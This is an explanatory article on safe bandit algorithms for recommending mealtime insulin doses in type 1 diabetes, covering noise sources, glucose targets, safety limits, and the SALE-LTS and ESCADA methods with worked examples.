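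Sensors can record some of these circumstances. *DAGs and GRaSP Causal Inference Algorithms Combined* (Contreras-Jiménez, Olivares-Rojas and colleagues, 2026) uses a public dataset from 25 people who wore a glucose sensor and a smartwatch for at least two weeks. Its variables include steps, heart rate, carbohydrate and insulin, but not alcohol, illness or the fat in a meal. The software would depend on the person to enter those before each dose.

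Accounting for more details of each meal also leaves fewer past meals to compare it with. Someone who eats three meals a day has about 90 results after a month, but only 30 are dinners. If exercise precedes one dinner in five and half of all dinners are high in fat, only about three will be high-fat dinners after exercise. A recommender can use results from similar meals, but it then has to assume how the effects of exercise and fat combine.

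### Absorption and miscounted carbohydrate

The body absorbs insulin faster from the abdomen than from the thigh, and often slowly and erratically from the fatty lumps (lipohypertrophy) that form where a person injects repeatedly. A person could record the injection site, but some variation would remain even with a complete diary, because the same dose at the same site acts somewhat differently from day to day. Nothing known before the meal predicts that difference, so a recommender has to treat it as noise.

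Errors in counting carbohydrate are another large source of noise, and researchers have measured them more thoroughly. *Assessing Carbohydrate Counting Accuracy*, a review by Amorim, Miranda and colleagues (2024), cites an average error of 15.4 grams per meal, or about 20%, among adults with type 1 diabetes. Among 140 adolescents in another study, 86% were accurate to within 20 grams but only 42% to within 10. The average error was larger in *Carbohydrate Estimation by a Mobile Phone-Based System Versus Self-Estimations*, at 28 grams among 19 participants, and a few errors reached 200 grams.

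Roversi, Vettoretti and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Carbohydrate Counting Error in Type 1 Diabetes Management*, examined the adult data behind the 20% figure. Fifty people had estimated the carbohydrate in 692 meals and snacks, and a dietitian had analysed the same food from their diaries. For meals of 40 to 60 grams, the average error was close to zero, but the standard deviation was 12 grams. The largest overcount among these meals was 70 grams, which would add seven units to the dose at a CR of 10.

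People underestimated 63% of the meals, especially large ones. For meals with more than 100 grams of carbohydrate, the average count was 29 grams too low. This part of the error follows a pattern, so a recommender could learn to give somewhat more insulin per counted gram for large meals. It could not remove the whole bias, because it has only the count, and a high count is sometimes an overestimate of a smaller meal. Roversi and colleagues' fullest model, which used the true carbohydrate content, explained only 35% of the variation in counting errors.

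Better measurement can reduce the remaining noise. In the phone study, a system that estimates carbohydrate from photographs cut the average error from 28 to 12 grams. Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues gave four chatbots written descriptions of 124 meals, including the weight of each food, in *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting* (2026). The average errors of these late-2025 models ranged from 2.7 to 6.0 grams. At a CR of 10, errors of that size change the dose by less than one unit of insulin, but anyone who hasn't weighed the food would still have to guess the portions.

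### A wrong count and a wrong ratio

Miscounting carbohydrates and using the wrong carbohydrate ratio (CR) can cause dose errors of similar size. Suppose someone needs one unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, and one unit lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL. A 60-gram meal requires 6 units. If they overcount by 20% and enter 72 grams, the calculator recommends 7.2 units, and glucose ends 60 mg/dL below target. If they count correctly but the calculator's CR is 20% too high, at 12 instead of 10, it recommends 5 units, and glucose ends 50 mg/dL above target. If the CR is 20% too low, at 8, it recommends 7.5 units, and glucose ends 75 mg/dL below target.

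The difference between a wrong CR and random counting errors appears over many meals. With a CR of 12, this person's glucose is about 50 mg/dL too high after every 60-gram meal, and changing the CR to 10 corrects this at all later meals. Random counting errors push glucose up after some meals and down after others. A person might count the same 60-gram plate as 72 grams on Monday and 48 on Tuesday. A CR of 12 would give the right dose on Monday and a CR of 8 would give it on Tuesday, but the software cannot predict the counting error before each meal. A CR of 10 is still the best choice, although glucose will continue to scatter around the target.

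Reacting too strongly to one result makes later doses less accurate. If the recommender raised the carbohydrate ratio (CR) to 12 grams per unit after Monday's low, Tuesday's carbohydrate count of 48 grams would produce a dose of 4 units instead of 6, leaving glucose 100 mg/dL above target.

A standard deviation of 12 grams in the carbohydrate count corresponds to 60 mg/dL in final glucose. Averaging over n meals reduces this uncertainty to 60/√n, or about 24 mg/dL after six meals. The software therefore needs about six meals to tell a steady error of 50 mg/dL from chance, using the common threshold of twice the uncertainty. If absorption, exercise and other causes add as much variance again, it needs about 12. This calculation assumes that the counting errors are independent, unlike the habitual miscounting that a different CR can offset.

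### When old results mislead

Averaging over more meals reduces noise only if the person's needs stay the same. *Trends in total daily dose and variability of insulin requirements* (Royston, Ware and colleagues, 2025) followed 48 people aged 10 to 16 who started automated insulin delivery soon after diagnosis. Their average daily insulin doubled from 27 to 54 units in about a year, then rose more slowly to 66 units by the fourth year. The early increase was probably due to the loss of their remaining insulin production. Growth and puberty may also have contributed, but the researchers lacked complete weight data and did not record puberty.

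If a person's daily insulin need rose steadily from 27 to 54 units over a year, their average daily total would be about 40 units, a quarter below their need at the end of the year. A recommender that gave every past meal equal weight would therefore lag and underdose. When needs fall, as they can when someone loses weight or becomes more active, the same lag produces an overdose. Giving recent meals more weight shortens the lag but leaves fewer results to average, so the estimate becomes noisier. Changing needs and noisy results also weaken the safety guarantees of bandit algorithms, as a later section explains.

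Royston and colleagues also found that automated basal insulin more than tripled over four years, from 12 to 41 units a day, while the boluses that users gave themselves, which did not adapt automatically, rose only from 15 to 25. They suggest that carbohydrate ratios may not have kept up, or that adolescents gave fewer boluses over time.

A three-day infection covers about nine meals, so a recommender that adapts slowly may raise its doses just as the person recovers, when the extra insulin becomes dangerous. If the person reports the illness, the software can keep the results from those meals separate.

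### Why some people need a different glucose target

Two people may need the same dose to reach 110 mg/dL but face different risks if their glucose falls below that level. One feels shaky at 65 and eats something, while the other has impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia and may notice nothing until confusion sets in. *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* (Boughton and Hovorka, 2024) explains that frequent lows weaken the body's hormonal response to falling glucose. The person loses both the warning symptoms and part of the defence that would slow the fall.

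Even when a person's insulin needs are well known, glucose after meals still varies, so the choice of target affects how often it falls too low. Suppose glucose after meals follows a bell curve around the target with a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL. With a target of 110, about 9% of meals end below 70. With a target of 130, about 2% do. If one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the higher target reduces each dose by 0.4 units, whatever the size of the meal. It also raises average glucose after meals by 20 mg/dL, which over years adds to the risk of complications. Someone who would sleep through a low may have more reason to accept that risk than someone who reliably notices lows.

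Greater variability is another reason to aim higher. At a target of 110, increasing the standard deviation from 30 to 40 raises the share of meals ending below 70 from 9% to 16%. Young children often have both risks. *Young children have higher variability of insulin requirements*, an analysis of 114 users of automated delivery, found that variation in insulin was higher in young children than in adults, by 6.4 percentage points during the day and 10.7 at night. *Benefits and Challenges of Current Closed-Loop Technologies in Children and Young People* reports that hypoglycaemia in children under seven often causes no symptoms and can last a long time, particularly at night.

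Pregnant women with type 1 diabetes need lower glucose, because tighter control reduces risks to the baby. Boughton and Hovorka give a target range of 3.5 to 7.8 mmol/L (63 to 140 mg/dL). Some automated systems let users choose a target. The Omnipod 5 accepts targets from 6.1 to 8.3 mmol/L (110 to 150 mg/dL), and CamAPS FX accepts targets as low as 4.4 mmol/L (79 mg/dL).

Glucose readings do not show whether a person felt a low or had someone nearby to help, so a recommender cannot work out the right target from them alone. The person and their clinician have to choose the target, and they may need to revisit it. Boughton and Hovorka cite a study of high-risk adults in which automated delivery reduced time in hypoglycaemia but did not improve awareness of it. But in a smaller study of ten adults with long-standing diabetes, awareness improved over 18 months, which might eventually allow a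 lower target.

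## How is dosing stated as a bandit problem with glucose limits?

A learned dose recommender takes as fixed inputs the glucose target and limits that a person and their clinician choose. It must find doses that bring glucose near the target without trying dangerous doses along the way. *Safe Linear Leveling Bandits* (Demirel, Ozdemir and Tekin, 2021) calls this task leveling, because the aim is to keep an outcome level rather than maximize it. That paper assumes that glucose changes linearly with dose. *ESCADA* (Demirel, Celik and Tekin, 2021) states the same problem for any smooth response, and this section uses that version.

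### The leveling problem

Before meal n, the software sees the context z (the meal's carbohydrate and the current glucose level). It recommends a dose d, between zero and a fixed maximum, and later receives one glucose reading:

y = f(z, d) + noise

The unknown function f gives the glucose level that a dose produces on average in that context. The noise averages zero and has the same known spread at every meal. Over N meals, the task is to

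minimise |f(z₁, d₁) − T| + … + |f(z_N, d_N) − T|

subject to Tmin ≤ f(z, d) ≤ Tmax at every meal.

Demirel and colleagues set the target T to 112.5 mg/dL, the level at which the risk scores used to compute LBGI and HBGI are zero. Their glucose limits are 70 and 180 mg/dL, and they take the reading 150 minutes after the meal.

Regret is the sum of the distances. It usually measures the shortfall from the best available action. Here the best possible distance is zero, because the problem assumes that some dose reaches the target in every context. This assumption can fail, since someone at 80 mg/dL who eats a few grams of carbohydrate may stay below 112.5 mg/dL even without insulin. In such cases, *Safe Linear Leveling Bandits* suggests measuring regret against the best available dose.

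Suppose that 10 grams of carbohydrate raise a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL and one unit of insulin lowers it by 50. If they start at 120 and eat 60 grams, then f = 120 + 300 − 50d. A dose of 6 units leaves glucose at 120 and adds 7.5 to the regret, while 5 units leave it at 170 and add 57.5. The safe doses run from 4.8 to 7 units, a range of 2.2 units. For a small child whose glucose falls by 200 mg/dL per unit, the range would be about half a unit.

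Regret is the same for a reading 30 mg/dL below the target as for one 30 above, although the low reading is more dangerous. Only the limits differ by direction, because the lower limit of 70 is closer to the target than the upper limit of 180. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning*, instead build the difference into the objective. Their method, for people on injections, gives a predicted reading well below target about five times the weight of one equally far above. It also scores eight predicted readings over two hours, whereas the leveling problem scores one. A dose can satisfy both limits at 150 minutes and still cause a low at four hours, as the remaining insulin acts.

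### Why maximising a reward does not fit

An ordinary bandit algorithm looks for the action with the largest outcome. It will learn to give no insulin if it is set to maximize glucose, and to overdose if it is set to minimize glucose. Many such algorithms also explore optimistically, which means they add a margin for uncertainty to each action's estimated outcome and choose the action with the highest total. Leveling needs a different rule for choosing doses, because a dose is promising if its plausible range of results includes the target.

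Methods for dose-finding trials do not fit either, because they typically weigh a drug's benefit against a separate measure of toxicity, while insulin's benefit and its main danger are both changes in glucose.

One apparent solution is to turn distance from the target into a reward and maximise it. Demirel and colleagues tested this with GP-UCB, a widely used algorithm for maximising an unknown smooth function. They ran it on 30 virtual patients from the UVA/Padova simulator, a mathematical model of people with type 1 diabetes. Each patient received 15 recommendations for each of 30 different meals. The table gives the three reward formulas, the reward at three distances from the target, and the share of results outside the limits.

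| Reward | 5 mg/dL off | 20 mg/dL off | 60 mg/dL off | Below 70 | Above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(distance + 1) | −1.8 | −3.0 | −4.1 | 26.2% | 17.9% |
| 1 − exp(distance / 20) | −0.3 | −1.7 | −19.1 | 28.7% | 8.0% |
| −distance | −5 | −20 | −60 | 6.5% | 2.2% |

All three rewards peak at the target and fall with distance from it, so without noise they would rank doses identically. Yet how often hypoglycaemia occurred varied more than fourfold among them. With the researchers' own rule, which models glucose directly, 0.1% of results were below 70 and 0.6% were above 180, even with its safety mechanism switched off.

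The shape of the reward probably explains much of the difference. GP-UCB predicts the result of an untried dose from the results of similar doses, which works only if the quantity it models changes smoothly with dose. Glucose does, but the logarithmic reward has a sharp peak at the target, where an error of just 5 mg/dL lowers the reward nearly half as much as an error of 60 mg/dL. The exponential reward is almost flat near the target and then falls steeply.

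A reward based on distance also loses the direction of the error. A distance of 40 mg/dL could mean a glucose of 72.5, which calls for less insulin next time, or 152.5, which calls for more. The software can't check the limits from distance alone either, because 50 above the target is safe and 50 below is not, so it would need a second model for glucose itself. A better-designed reward might narrow the gap in the table, but someone would have to find one for each problem, and testing candidates on patients would cause the low glucose that the software should prevent.

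### Why the first dose needs a seed set

Before the first meal, the software has no results for judging doses. If the limits apply from that meal on, someone has to supply at least one dose known to be safe. For this reason, Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) call a known safe action "absolutely necessary" in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*. In the leveling problem, the seed set contains the doses that the software treats as safe in each context before it learns anything.

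Taking no insulin can't serve as the seed. It would avoid an insulin-induced low, but in the example above it would leave glucose at 420 mg/dL, far over the upper limit. If there were only a lower limit, the software could start at zero and work upwards, but glucose would be high after many meals.

A seed is useful only if the result of one dose also gives information about nearby doses. Suppose that 6 units leave glucose at 120 mg/dL and that changing the dose by one unit can move glucose by at most 80 mg/dL. Then 6.5 units must leave it between 80 and 160, so that dose is known to be safe before anyone tries it. A dose of 7 units might leave it at 40, so the software cannot yet recommend it. Without such a bound, the software could not rule out danger from a dose even 0.1 units larger than the seed.

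Meals also limit how the software can gather evidence. Some safe optimisation methods repeat known safe actions until they can determine whether a new one is safe. But a person takes one dose for a meal and cannot eat the same meal again to try a different dose.

Both leveling papers take the seed from a standard calculator. In *Safe Linear Leveling Bandits*, Demirel and colleagues first tuned the calculator's settings for each virtual patient until more than 99% of its doses were safe. A real calculator may be much less accurate. If the seed came from the calculator in the earlier example, which had the wrong CR and gave a dose that lowered glucose to 60, the safety guarantee would not hold from the first meal.

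A seed can also be safe but unhelpful. Pacchiano and colleagues studied bandits that maximise a reward while keeping a cost below a threshold τ. Their upper bound on regret grows with

(1 − r₀) / (τ − c₀)

where r₀ and c₀ are the reward and cost of the known safe action and 1 is the highest possible reward. Learning can therefore be slow if the starting action performs poorly and its cost is already near the threshold.

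### Safe at every meal or safe on average

Researchers use "safe" for several different requirements. The strictest one commonly used for bandits, as in the leveling problem, is that with high probability every dose recommended over the whole run of meals keeps f within the limits. If the permitted failure probability is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the run contains no unsafe dose. A 5% risk at each meal would be a far weaker requirement, since it would allow four or five unsafe doses in a month of 90 meals.

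Pacchiano and colleagues point out that such limits often make an algorithm overly conservative, and they also study a limit on expected cost, which an algorithm that picks its action partly at random has to meet only on average over its random choices. This would work badly for a two-sided glucose limit. In the example above, doses of 4 and 7.5 units are both unsafe, because they would leave glucose at 220 and 45 respectively. An algorithm that chose between them by tossing a coin would still produce an average of 132.5, well within the limits.

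Averaging over situations causes a similar problem. Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan (2025), in *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression*, note that slack in one context could then offset a violation in another. For example, cautious doses at breakfast could make up for dangerous doses at dinner. Hu and colleagues therefore apply the limit to each context separately, though they acknowledge that an individual result can still exceed it.

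The effect of a limit on expected cost depends on how the cost is defined. Hu and colleagues describe a drug trial in which the cost is 1 if the patient has an adverse event and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the probability of the event. If the event is a glucose reading below 70 mg/dL, a limit of 0.02 means that no more than 2% of meals may end in hypoglycaemia. This is much closer to what a patient wants than a limit on average glucose. But a yes-or-no record discards most of the information in each reading. In a month of 90 meals, a 2% rate would give about two lows and a 4% rate about four, too few to tell the rates apart.

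### No worse than a baseline

Another approach compares the learner with an existing policy, which for insulin would be the person's usual calculator. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, started from a company that wants to test new strategies without letting its revenue fall below a baseline at any time. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, added context. After every round t, their algorithm must satisfy

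learner's total expected reward ≥ (1 − α) × baseline's total expected reward

where α is the fraction of performance that the user is willing to risk. The algorithm tries a new action only if the inequality would hold even under the worst plausible estimate, and otherwise repeats the baseline action.

Because the rule applies to totals, good rounds can offset bad ones. Suppose the reward is the probability that glucose ends in range, the calculator scores 0.7 per meal and α is 0.1. The learner then needs an average of at least 0.63. If it scores 0.8 per meal for 50 meals, its total is 40, and the rule requires only 31.5. Glucose could then have no chance of ending in range for the next 13 meals, and the learner would still satisfy the rule. Patients can't tolerate a run of bad outcomes like that, although a company can. *Distributed Multi-Task Learning for Stochastic Bandits with Context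 Distribution and Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) instead applies the comparison in every round, so good rounds can't offset bad ones.

Even then, if the calculator's usual doses often cause lows, equally dangerous new doses will pass the comparison. A reward based on time in range could also hide a rise in lows that is offset by a fall in highs, so the comparison needs a separate measure of hypoglycaemia. Seldonian algorithms, covered in a later section, test a new policy against a baseline before adopting it.

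### Limits on the actual reading

The leveling guarantee applies to f, the average response, but the person experiences the actual glucose level. Suppose that actual levels follow a bell curve around f with a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL, as in the earlier example about targets. Every row of this table satisfies the limit 70 ≤ f ≤ 180.

| Average response f | Results below 70 | Results above 180 |
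|---|---|---|
| 80 mg/dL | 37% | Under 0.1% |
| 100 mg/dL | 16% | 0.4% |
| 112.5 mg/dL | 8% | 1% |
| 125 mg/dL | 3% | 3% |
| 140 mg/dL | 1% | 9% |

In the leveling problem, a dose with an average response of 80 mg/dL is "safe", but it causes hypoglycaemia after more than one meal in three. A learner with zero regret would always choose doses with an average response of 112.5 mg/dL, and glucose would still fall below 70 mg/dL after about one meal in 13. Sensor error accounts for only part of the scatter in real readings.

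Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, place the limit on the realised cost, meaning the cost that actually occurs. If C is that cost and τ the threshold, each action must satisfy

P(C ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the risk the user accepts in each round. Their main concern is an action that changes the scatter as well as the average. Insulin plausibly behaves this way. If the error in a dose's effect has a standard deviation of 10% of the dose, then at 50 mg/dL per unit, a 3-unit dose gives a scatter of 15 mg/dL and a 9-unit dose gives 45. If both doses aim for 110, glucose falls below 70 after about 0.4% of the small meals and 19% of the large ones. The leveling problem, with its constant noise, treats the two doses as equally safe.

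In their model, the dose multiplies both the average cost and the noise. An action meets the requirement if

g(dose) × (average cost + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ

where g is a known dose-response curve that rises from 0 to 1, and κ is an upper bound on the size of the noise. For δ = 5%, the safety margin is about 2.4κ. A bell curve with standard deviation κ would need only 1.6κ, so the extra caution is the price of not knowing the exact distribution. The algorithm also allows separately for error in its estimate of the average cost. More data reduces that error but leaves the noise in each result unchanged.

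Across ten thresholds, Dragazis and Pacchiano's algorithm exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13% to 24% for a method that limits only the expected cost. The gap is unsurprising because the comparison method was not designed to control individual results, but it shows how much the definition of the limit can matter. They used synthetic data and records of ageing batteries, where electric current was the dose and temperature was the cost, and left clinical tests for later.

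Their method would need changes before it could handle mealtime insulin. Its cost limit has only one side, and a zero dose has zero cost, so the method needs no outside seed. Adding an upper glucose limit would make a seed necessary again and could leave no acceptable dose. With a standard deviation of 30, the best possible average is 125, halfway between the limits, and nearly 7% of results still fall outside them, so no dose could keep that share to 5%. A more workable rule would set separate risk limits for low and high glucose. Limiting lows to 2% requires an average of about 132, at which about 5% of results exceed 180.

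### What the bandit form leaves out

A bandit treats each meal as a separate problem and ignores the effect of one dose on the next meal. In the version of the leveling problem that Demirel and colleagues test, the context does not include insulin on board, so two dinners with the same carbohydrate and starting glucose look identical. If two units are still active before one of the dinners, the same dose will eventually leave the example person's glucose about 100 mg/dL lower than at the other.

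Adding insulin on board to the context would let the software respond to earlier doses. Cai and colleagues use insulin on board to cap the final meal dose. But a bandit would still choose the dose for an afternoon snack without accounting for how that dose restricts the choice at dinner. This matters a good deal when meals are two hours apart, but little when they are five hours apart.

Full reinforcement learning accounts for these effects by learning how each action changes the person's state and choosing actions for their total result over time. The diabetes simulator in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds each bolus to a model of the insulin under the skin, where it can affect later decisions, and blocks doses that come too close together.

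Safety is harder to ensure in this setting. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that an experimental action can lead to a state from which even the trusted baseline policy recovers slowly. For instance, too much insulin at lunch could cause a low, then a high from the sugar eaten to treat it, and then a difficult correction at dinner. Pacchiano and colleagues cite safe methods for full reinforcement learning, but these methods cover problems with a small set of states or a linear structure, and also start from a known safe policy or action.

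A bandit has much less to learn than full reinforcement learning because it ignores how one meal's dose affects the next meal. It only has to learn how context and dose relate to one later glucose reading, and every meal supplies a complete example. Full reinforcement learning also has to learn how glucose and active insulin carry over between decisions, from the same 90 or so meals a month. The simpler problem also makes it possible to calculate a safe range of doses for the upcoming meal and show it to a clinician.

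## How do safe bandit algorithms choose the next dose?

To calculate such a range, an algorithm needs a model that predicts glucose for every dose and puts an interval around each prediction. The algorithm rules out doses whose interval crosses a glucose limit and picks one of the rest. Demirel and colleagues designed two algorithms for the leveling problem. SALE-LTS (Safe Leveling via Linear Thompson Sampling) handles the linear version, and ESCADA (Efficient Safety and Context Aware Dose Allocation) handles any smooth response. *Safe Bayesian Optimization using Interior-Point Methods* (Krishnamoorthy and Doyle, 2022) proposes a method that guards only against low glucose and starts from half a unit of insulin instead of a calculator's advice.

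The same meal can illustrate all three. Someone with a glucose level of 110 mg/dL eats 50 grams of carbohydrate. As before, 10 grams raise this person's glucose by 50 mg/dL and one unit of insulin lowers it by 50, so a dose d leaves glucose at

f(d) = 110 + 250 − 50d = 360 − 50d

With a target of 110, the best dose is 5 units. The software does not have this formula, so it has to find the dose from noisy results while keeping f between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

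### SALE-LTS and the linear model

SALE-LTS predicts glucose as a weighted sum of three inputs: the carbohydrate in the meal, the current glucose level and the dose. In the example, the true weights are 5, 1 and −50. Let x stand for the list of inputs at a meal and θ for the list of weights, so that the prediction is xᵀθ. Before each meal, the algorithm estimates the weights from the inputs xᵢ and glucose results oᵢ of all earlier meals:

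θ̂ = V⁻¹ × (sum of oᵢxᵢ), where V = λI + (sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ)

This is regularised least squares, which finds the weights that best fit the past results. The constant λ pulls the weights slightly towards zero so that the formula works even after one or two meals. The matrix V records how much the past meals varied. For example, if the person has always taken 5 units for 50 grams, the data cannot separate the effect of the insulin from the effect of the food.

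Around the estimate, SALE-LTS draws a confidence region, which is a set of weights that contains the true ones with high probability. Each set of weights in the region gives its own prediction for a dose, and together these predictions fill the interval

xᵀθ̂ ± β√(xᵀV⁻¹x)

The square root is small for meals and doses like those in the record and large for unfamiliar ones. A dose is safe if the whole interval lies within the limits:

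xᵀθ̂ − β√(xᵀV⁻¹x) ≥ 70 and xᵀθ̂ + β√(xᵀV⁻¹x) ≤ 180

A dose with a prediction of 110 ± 30 passes, but one with a prediction of 95 ± 30 fails because 65 is below the lower limit. The seed doses stay available even if their intervals fail the test, so the algorithm always has a dose to recommend.

The multiplier β depends on the size of the noise and on upper bounds for the inputs and weights, which someone has to supply in advance. It is also large because the guarantee covers every meal of the run at once. An ordinary 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, while the formula for β gives more than five for a run of 450 meals with a 5% chance of any failure.

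SALE-LTS chooses among the safe doses by adding a random perturbation to its estimated weights and recommending the safe dose that the perturbed weights predict will bring glucose nearest the target. The perturbation is larger where the estimate is less certain. Acting on a randomly drawn plausible model is called Thompson sampling. Suppose the estimated effect of insulin is −50 mg/dL per unit, but the data also fit −45 and −55. With the other weights unchanged, a draw of −45 leads to a dose of 5.6 units in the example, and a draw of −55 leads to 4.5. The results of these different doses then show which value is right. An algorithm that always used its best estimate could settle on a poor dose and never collect the evidence against it.

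Demirel and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the regret of SALE-LTS over N meals grows no faster than

N^(1/2) × (log N)^(3/2) × d^(3/2) × (log d)^(1/2)

where d is here the number of inputs. If the logarithms are ignored, four times as many meals give only twice the total regret, so the average distance from the target halves. An earlier Thompson-sampling algorithm that maximises a reward without any safety limit has a bound of the same order. More context is costly, however. Going from three inputs to six multiplies the d^(3/2) factor by 2.8.

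The proof requires a linear response, noise with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, a seed dose that is actually safe at every meal and, in every context, some dose that reaches the target. Even then, the bound describes long-run growth and is of little use for judging a patient's first month. For 90 meals, three inputs and noise of 10 mg/dL, the bound on distance from the target is more than 400 mg/dL per meal, while the safety limits alone keep each distance below 70 mg/dL.

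If the true response is curved, more data make the interval narrower around the wrong line. A flexible model reduces this risk.

### Gaussian processes

ESCADA models glucose with a Gaussian process, which treats the glucose level at every dose as uncertain and assumes that any group of these levels follows a joint bell curve. A function called the kernel determines how similar the results of two meals should be. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

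k(x, x′) = s² exp(−distance² / 2ℓ²)

where s is the uncertainty before any data and ℓ is the distance over which results stay similar. The distance can take in carbohydrate and starting glucose as well as dose, so a 55-gram lunch also gives information about a 50-gram one.

After some meals, the model predicts the result of a new meal x and the variance of that prediction:

μ(x) = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

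variance(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

Here y lists each past result minus the level expected before any data, k lists the kernel values between the new meal and each past meal, K holds the kernel values between every pair of past meals, and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the new meal is similar to past ones, the prediction is close to their results and the uncertainty is small, but as the similarity decreases, the prediction returns to the level expected before any data.

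Suppose the model for the example meal predicts a glucose level of 110 mg/dL at every dose, with a standard deviation of 40. The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and ℓ is one unit of insulin. The person takes 4 units, and their glucose ends at 160 mg/dL. The table shows the model's predictions after this one result.

| Dose | Predicted glucose | Standard deviation | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
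| 3 units | 139 mg/dL | 32 mg/dL | 210 mg/dL |
| 4 units | 157 mg/dL | 10 mg/dL | 160 mg/dL |
| 5 units | 139 mg/dL | 32 mg/dL | 110 mg/dL |
| 6 units | 116 mg/dL | 40 mg/dL | 60 mg/dL |

The predictions for 3 and 5 units are identical because both doses are one unit from 4, the only dose with a result. Any clinician would expect glucose to end higher after 3 units than after 4, but this model has no information about whether insulin raises or lowers glucose until it has results from several doses.

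Cai and colleagues warn that a model that contradicts physiology can push the dose in the wrong direction, so they built the known effects of insulin and carbohydrate into their Gaussian process. Before any data are added, the model predicts that glucose falls linearly with insulin and rises linearly with carbohydrate. During fitting, the software must keep the linear insulin effect strong enough to outweigh any opposite slope that the kernel could add, so predicted glucose always falls as the dose rises. ESCADA does not have this constraint.

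### How ESCADA picks a dose

Before each meal, ESCADA calculates an interval for every dose, from μ − √β × (standard deviation) to μ + √β × (standard deviation). It then widens the safe set, starting from the seed doses. An untried dose d′ joins if the set already contains a dose d for which

lower end(d) − L × |d − d′| ≥ 70 and upper end(d) + L × |d − d′| ≤ 180

where L is the most that one unit of insulin could change glucose. In the general theory, the kernel defines the distance between doses. Demirel and colleagues note that the plain difference works for insulin if L is much larger than the person's correction factor (CF).

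The safe set never shrinks, so it keeps any seed dose that was unsafe from the start and any dose that becomes unsafe when the person's insulin needs fall. ESCADA then relies on its predictions to avoid these doses.

A rule called TACO (target-based confident acquisition) makes the choice:

1. It finds the safe doses whose intervals contain the target.
2. If there are any, it recommends the one whose predicted glucose is closest to the target.
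3. If there are none, it recommends the dose with the widest interval from a grid of safe doses.

An untested dose has a wide interval, which is likely to contain the target, so the rule explores somewhat even when selecting doses to reach the target. It selects a dose purely to gain information only when the data rule out every safe dose as the best one. SafeOpt, an earlier and widely used safe optimisation algorithm, also selects doses specifically to widen the safe set. Demirel and colleagues object that this leads to unnecessary trials at the edge of the set, where results are often poor.

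The ESCADA paper also describes a Thompson-sampling variant, STS. It draws a glucose curve at random from the Gaussian process and recommends the safe dose at which that curve comes closest to the target. STS widens the safe set as ESCADA does, but the paper gives no regret bound for it.

### From 4 units to 5

Suppose the seed for the example meal is 4 units, which leaves glucose at 160 mg/dL. For simplicity, assume that each dose tried has an interval of ±10 mg/dL around its true average, and that L is 60 mg/dL per unit, a little more than the true 50. Each time, the person takes the largest dose in the safe set.

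| Meal | Dose taken | Interval | Distance to 180 | Largest new step (distance / 60) | New upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 units | 150 to 170 mg/dL | 10 mg/dL | 0.17 units | 4.17 units |
| 2 | 4.17 units | 142 to 162 mg/dL | 18 mg/dL | 0.31 units | 4.47 units |
| 3 | 4.47 units | 126 to 146 mg/dL | 34 mg/dL | 0.56 units | 5.03 units |

After three results, the safe set contains the best dose of 5 units. The steps grow as glucose moves away from the upper limit. At first, no safe dose has an interval that contains 110, so TACO picks the dose with the widest interval. After the first meal, the safe set also extends down to 3.83 units, where the interval is as wide as at 4.17 units. TACO might therefore choose the lower dose, which would leave glucose even higher.

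The limit on high glucose keeps the steps small. The rule allows for the possibility that an extra unit of insulin raises glucose by 60 mg/dL, from 170 to 230, although insulin does not raise glucose. If the software were programmed to assume that more insulin can only lower glucose, a dose increase would have to respect only the lower limit. After the first result, the lower end of the interval is 150, so the software could raise the dose by (150 − 70) / 60 = 1.33 units, to 5.33. The best dose would then be allowed from the second meal.

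Losalka and Scarlett (2022) studied this kind of knowledge in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*. They considered functions that rise steadily with one "safety" variable, as a drug's toxicity rises with its dose. Their algorithm tries points where the upper end of the interval just touches the safety threshold. They proved that it can reach every safe point if the function is continuous and a zero setting is always safe. If the function does not rise steadily, unsafe points can separate some safe points from the seed. *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (2024) extends the approach to problems with a separate safety function. Both methods limit the outcome on only one side, so mealtime dosing would still need a rule for high glucose.

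The larger the step, the more its safety depends on L. Suppose another person also ends at 160 mg/dL after 4 units, but their glucose falls by 80 mg/dL per unit while the software assumes at most 60. Jumping to 5.33 units would take them down to 53 mg/dL. Under ESCADA's slower rule, the upper edge after three results would be 5.15 units, which would take them to 68, and the earlier results would already have indicated a dose near 4.6. A more cautious L also slows dose increases. In the original example, an L of 100 would delay the 5-unit dose until after five results instead of three.

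The assumed interval of ±10 mg/dL is optimistically narrow. At ±20, the upper end at 4 units would be 180, and the safe set could not grow until repeated doses had narrowed the interval. If individual results have a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL, narrowing a two-standard-deviation interval to ±10 by repeating one dose would take 36 meals. A Gaussian process reduces that number by also using results from similar meals and doses, which is the practical reason for using one.

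### What the three theorems guarantee

Demirel and colleagues proved three theorems about ESCADA. All three assume that the noise follows a bell curve with known variance. They also assume that f is smooth, meaning that it belongs to the family of functions the kernel can represent and that its norm, which measures how sharply it varies, is below a known bound.

Theorem 1 shows that if the seed set is safe in every context, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every dose ESCADA recommends keeps f within the limits at every meal. The proof goes step by step from the seed set. If all doses in the current set are safe, any new dose is close enough to one of them that even the steepest possible change would keep glucose within the limits. The argument can fail only if f leaves its interval at some meal, and β is chosen to keep the probability of that below δ.

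The required β is very large:

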